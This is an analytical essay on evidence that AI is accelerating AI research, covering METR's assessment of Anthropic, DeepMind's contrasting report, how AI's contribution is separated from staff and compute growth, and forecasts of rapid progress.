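The successor curve depends on whether better AI helps build better AI, and most of the evidence about that is inside companies. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, got an unusually close look at Anthropic. It concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade.

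According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal records of test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis. The evaluators did not try the unreleased models themselves.

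In the main published measurement, METR compared how fast scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose before and after October 2025. It could include models that Anthropic never sold, dating them from the day most employees could use them. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at the public models could argue for a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change in pace, but that the newer internal models make a lasting change more likely.

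| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Before adding the latest internal models | About 1.7 times |
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

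The range from 1.1 to 2.9 is wide because capability has no natural unit. Suppose a model learns to solve one group of problems in the first year and a harder group in the second. Whether it improved faster in the second year depends on how much harder the second group is, and a list of right and wrong answers doesn't measure that. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the result changes with the assumption about how difficulty is spread across tasks, and that METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

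Saturation makes the problem worse. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's own tests. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that this left nobody sure how good the model was, or whether the apparent acceleration of the preceding months was real. METR also lists the growing saturation of Anthropic's tests as a source of uncertainty in its new estimate.

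METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Earlier scores may have understated how good Anthropic's models were, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may have tuned its models to the tests less than other developers did. If the first explanation is right, the true acceleration is smaller than the headline figure.

### Evidence the public cannot see

Besides the index, METR considered estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving, forecasts for future models, and details of what might hold research back. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative. It told METR it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

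That reason is plausible, since describing what makes research faster would help a competitor. But outsiders still have to trust METR's judgement on the central question. The METR team was not unanimous. One member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and Bot Mutiny reports that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Readers who regard METR as careful and independent have good reason to believe the acceleration is substantial, but they can't check its size.

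Much can depend on how an estimate is worded. Anthropic's earlier public risk report, from August, put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher, although Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

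That threshold has two parts, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment. First, Anthropic must observe or expect its models to be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Second, the cause must plausibly be AI doing research, not growth in computing power or other resources. Cotra read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

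Anthropic announced on 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, that it had met the threshold. It based this judgement on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models", so the announcement does not independently confirm METR's measurement. The disagreement with Cotra may also be smaller than it looks. METR compared recent progress with a period of nineteen months, whereas the threshold refers to the *fastest* sustained rate before AI made much difference. If Anthropic had a period of particularly fast progress before then, its recent progress would be less than double that rate.

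### Google DeepMind's different answer

By contrast, Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, reported in October 2026 that AI research had not significantly accelerated from end to end. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), AI had automated some parts of the work, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

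The 88% figure measures changes rather than hours, so it is compatible with AI having saved a great deal of labour. An engineer who once spent a day writing a piece of code may now spend ten minutes telling an AI system what to write, and that change still counts as one that needed a person. The figure does suggest that few parts of the process run without anyone's attention.

The steady index is stronger evidence, and several explanations could reconcile it with METR's findings. Anthropic may have automated more of its research than DeepMind has. The two companies also use different indices, so the same improvement could look like acceleration on one and steady progress on the other. Or AI may have sped up programming at DeepMind without affecting what limits the pace of its research, such as the wait for computers.

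Weeks later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different emphasis. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article describes this self-improvement as AI systems helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve the systems that follow.

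Kavukcuoglu's remark doesn't necessarily contradict the October report. In this broad sense, a laboratory practises recursive self-improvement whenever its models help fix the code for the next one, even if overall progress is no faster. A company can release models more often without raising capability faster, if each improvement is smaller. Things may also have changed between the two statements. An interview with an executive is much weaker evidence than a technical assessment, even though both come from companies.

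### Separating AI's contribution from everything else

People, computers and data also improve AI, and companies have been adding more of each. Measuring what AI contributes would require comparing two otherwise identical research teams, one with the latest models and one with older models or none. The Darwin Gödel Machine experiment included roughly this kind of comparison. A company competing to release the next model has little reason to withhold the latest models from half of its researchers for such a test.

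A simple calculation shows how much other inputs could explain. Cotra assumes that researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that the pace of software progress is proportional to the square root of the two multiplied together. If a laboratory increased its staff by half and doubled its computers for experiments, the pace would at first rise by a factor of

√(1.5 × 2) = 1.73,

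with no help from AI.

METR's method allows for part of this. Anthropic was already hiring people and adding computers before October 2025, and even steady progress needs growing inputs because the easy ideas run out. Only faster growth in those inputs would therefore explain faster progress. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. It thought that causes other than AI had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%, a guess it calls substantially uncertain.

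Anthropic's researchers disagreed about the cause. One said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that AI had led them to try far more ideas. Both may be right about their own part of the work.

Acceleration can also come from a new method that people found. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability, and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A reader could not tell from a graph of that acceleration alone whether a person or an AI system had thought of the method.

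People's reports of their own productivity are a poor substitute for measuring it. In informal Slack polls, where people voted with emoji, Anthropic staff said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In May, its review of Anthropic's February risk report (METR, 2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey for its small size, coarse answer options and badly framed questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

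Counting lines of code is not much better. A July note from METR (2026) lists reasons why output at Anthropic might overstate progress. AI might use more than twice as many lines as a person to do the same thing. Much of the extra code might be for minor jobs that nobody would have bothered with before, and might be worth only 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code. Some researchers might be writing programs with AI because it is fun.

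Yet if overall progress has doubled, we should expect a large gain in personal productivity. Suppose capability rises by three units a year, two from better software and one from more computing power. To double that to six while computing power still adds only one, software has to add five, 2.5 times as much as before. If software and computing power had contributed equally at first, software would have to improve three times as fast. On Cotra's square-root assumption, researchers then have to work 2.5² to 3² times as fast, or roughly six to nine. She gives a range of four to nine to allow for some uncertainty about the speed-up, then raises her central guess to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster.

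The number is close to the 12 in the staff polls, but this may be a coincidence. The July note's guess was that speeding up researchers about 3.5 times, roughly a third of Cotra's figure, would be enough to double overall research and development. If experiments cannot go ahead without more computers, as in the pessimistic version of the compute bottleneck discussed earlier, no amount of extra labour would be enough. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck holding Anthropic back, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

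People also still help design AI models. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". When agents did work alone, as in PostTrainBench, they trained small models, not their own successors. So even a perfect measurement of AI's contribution today would show whether teams of people and AI get better at designing models as the AI improves. It would not rule out a limit that appears only when AI works without people.

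### Forecasts

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026) sharply shortens the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. All the forecasters in the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial and deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give AI a 35% to 65% chance of beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

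These are predictions, and the main evidence for them is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, Anthropic. The forecast is therefore not a second, independent reason to expect rapid progress for anyone who has already taken METR's findings into account. If the acceleration at Anthropic turned out to be 1.3 times, or mostly due to hiring, the case for the shorter dates would weaken too.

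Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive projection leads to superintelligence within a year. By METR's estimate, Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress, at the old rate, in the past year. If each further two years' worth took half as long as the one before, the whole series would take only one more year, as in Solomonoff's example. But the times can't keep halving indefinitely. The projection also assumes that each gain in capability produces a similar gain in the speed of research, and one acceleration is not enough to establish that.

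Recently, forecasters have instead predicted too little acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. These errors are a good reason to distrust confident predictions of slow progress. They are weaker evidence about whether progress will continue past the level of the best human researchers, because nobody has yet observed a laboratory where AI systems of that ability do the research.
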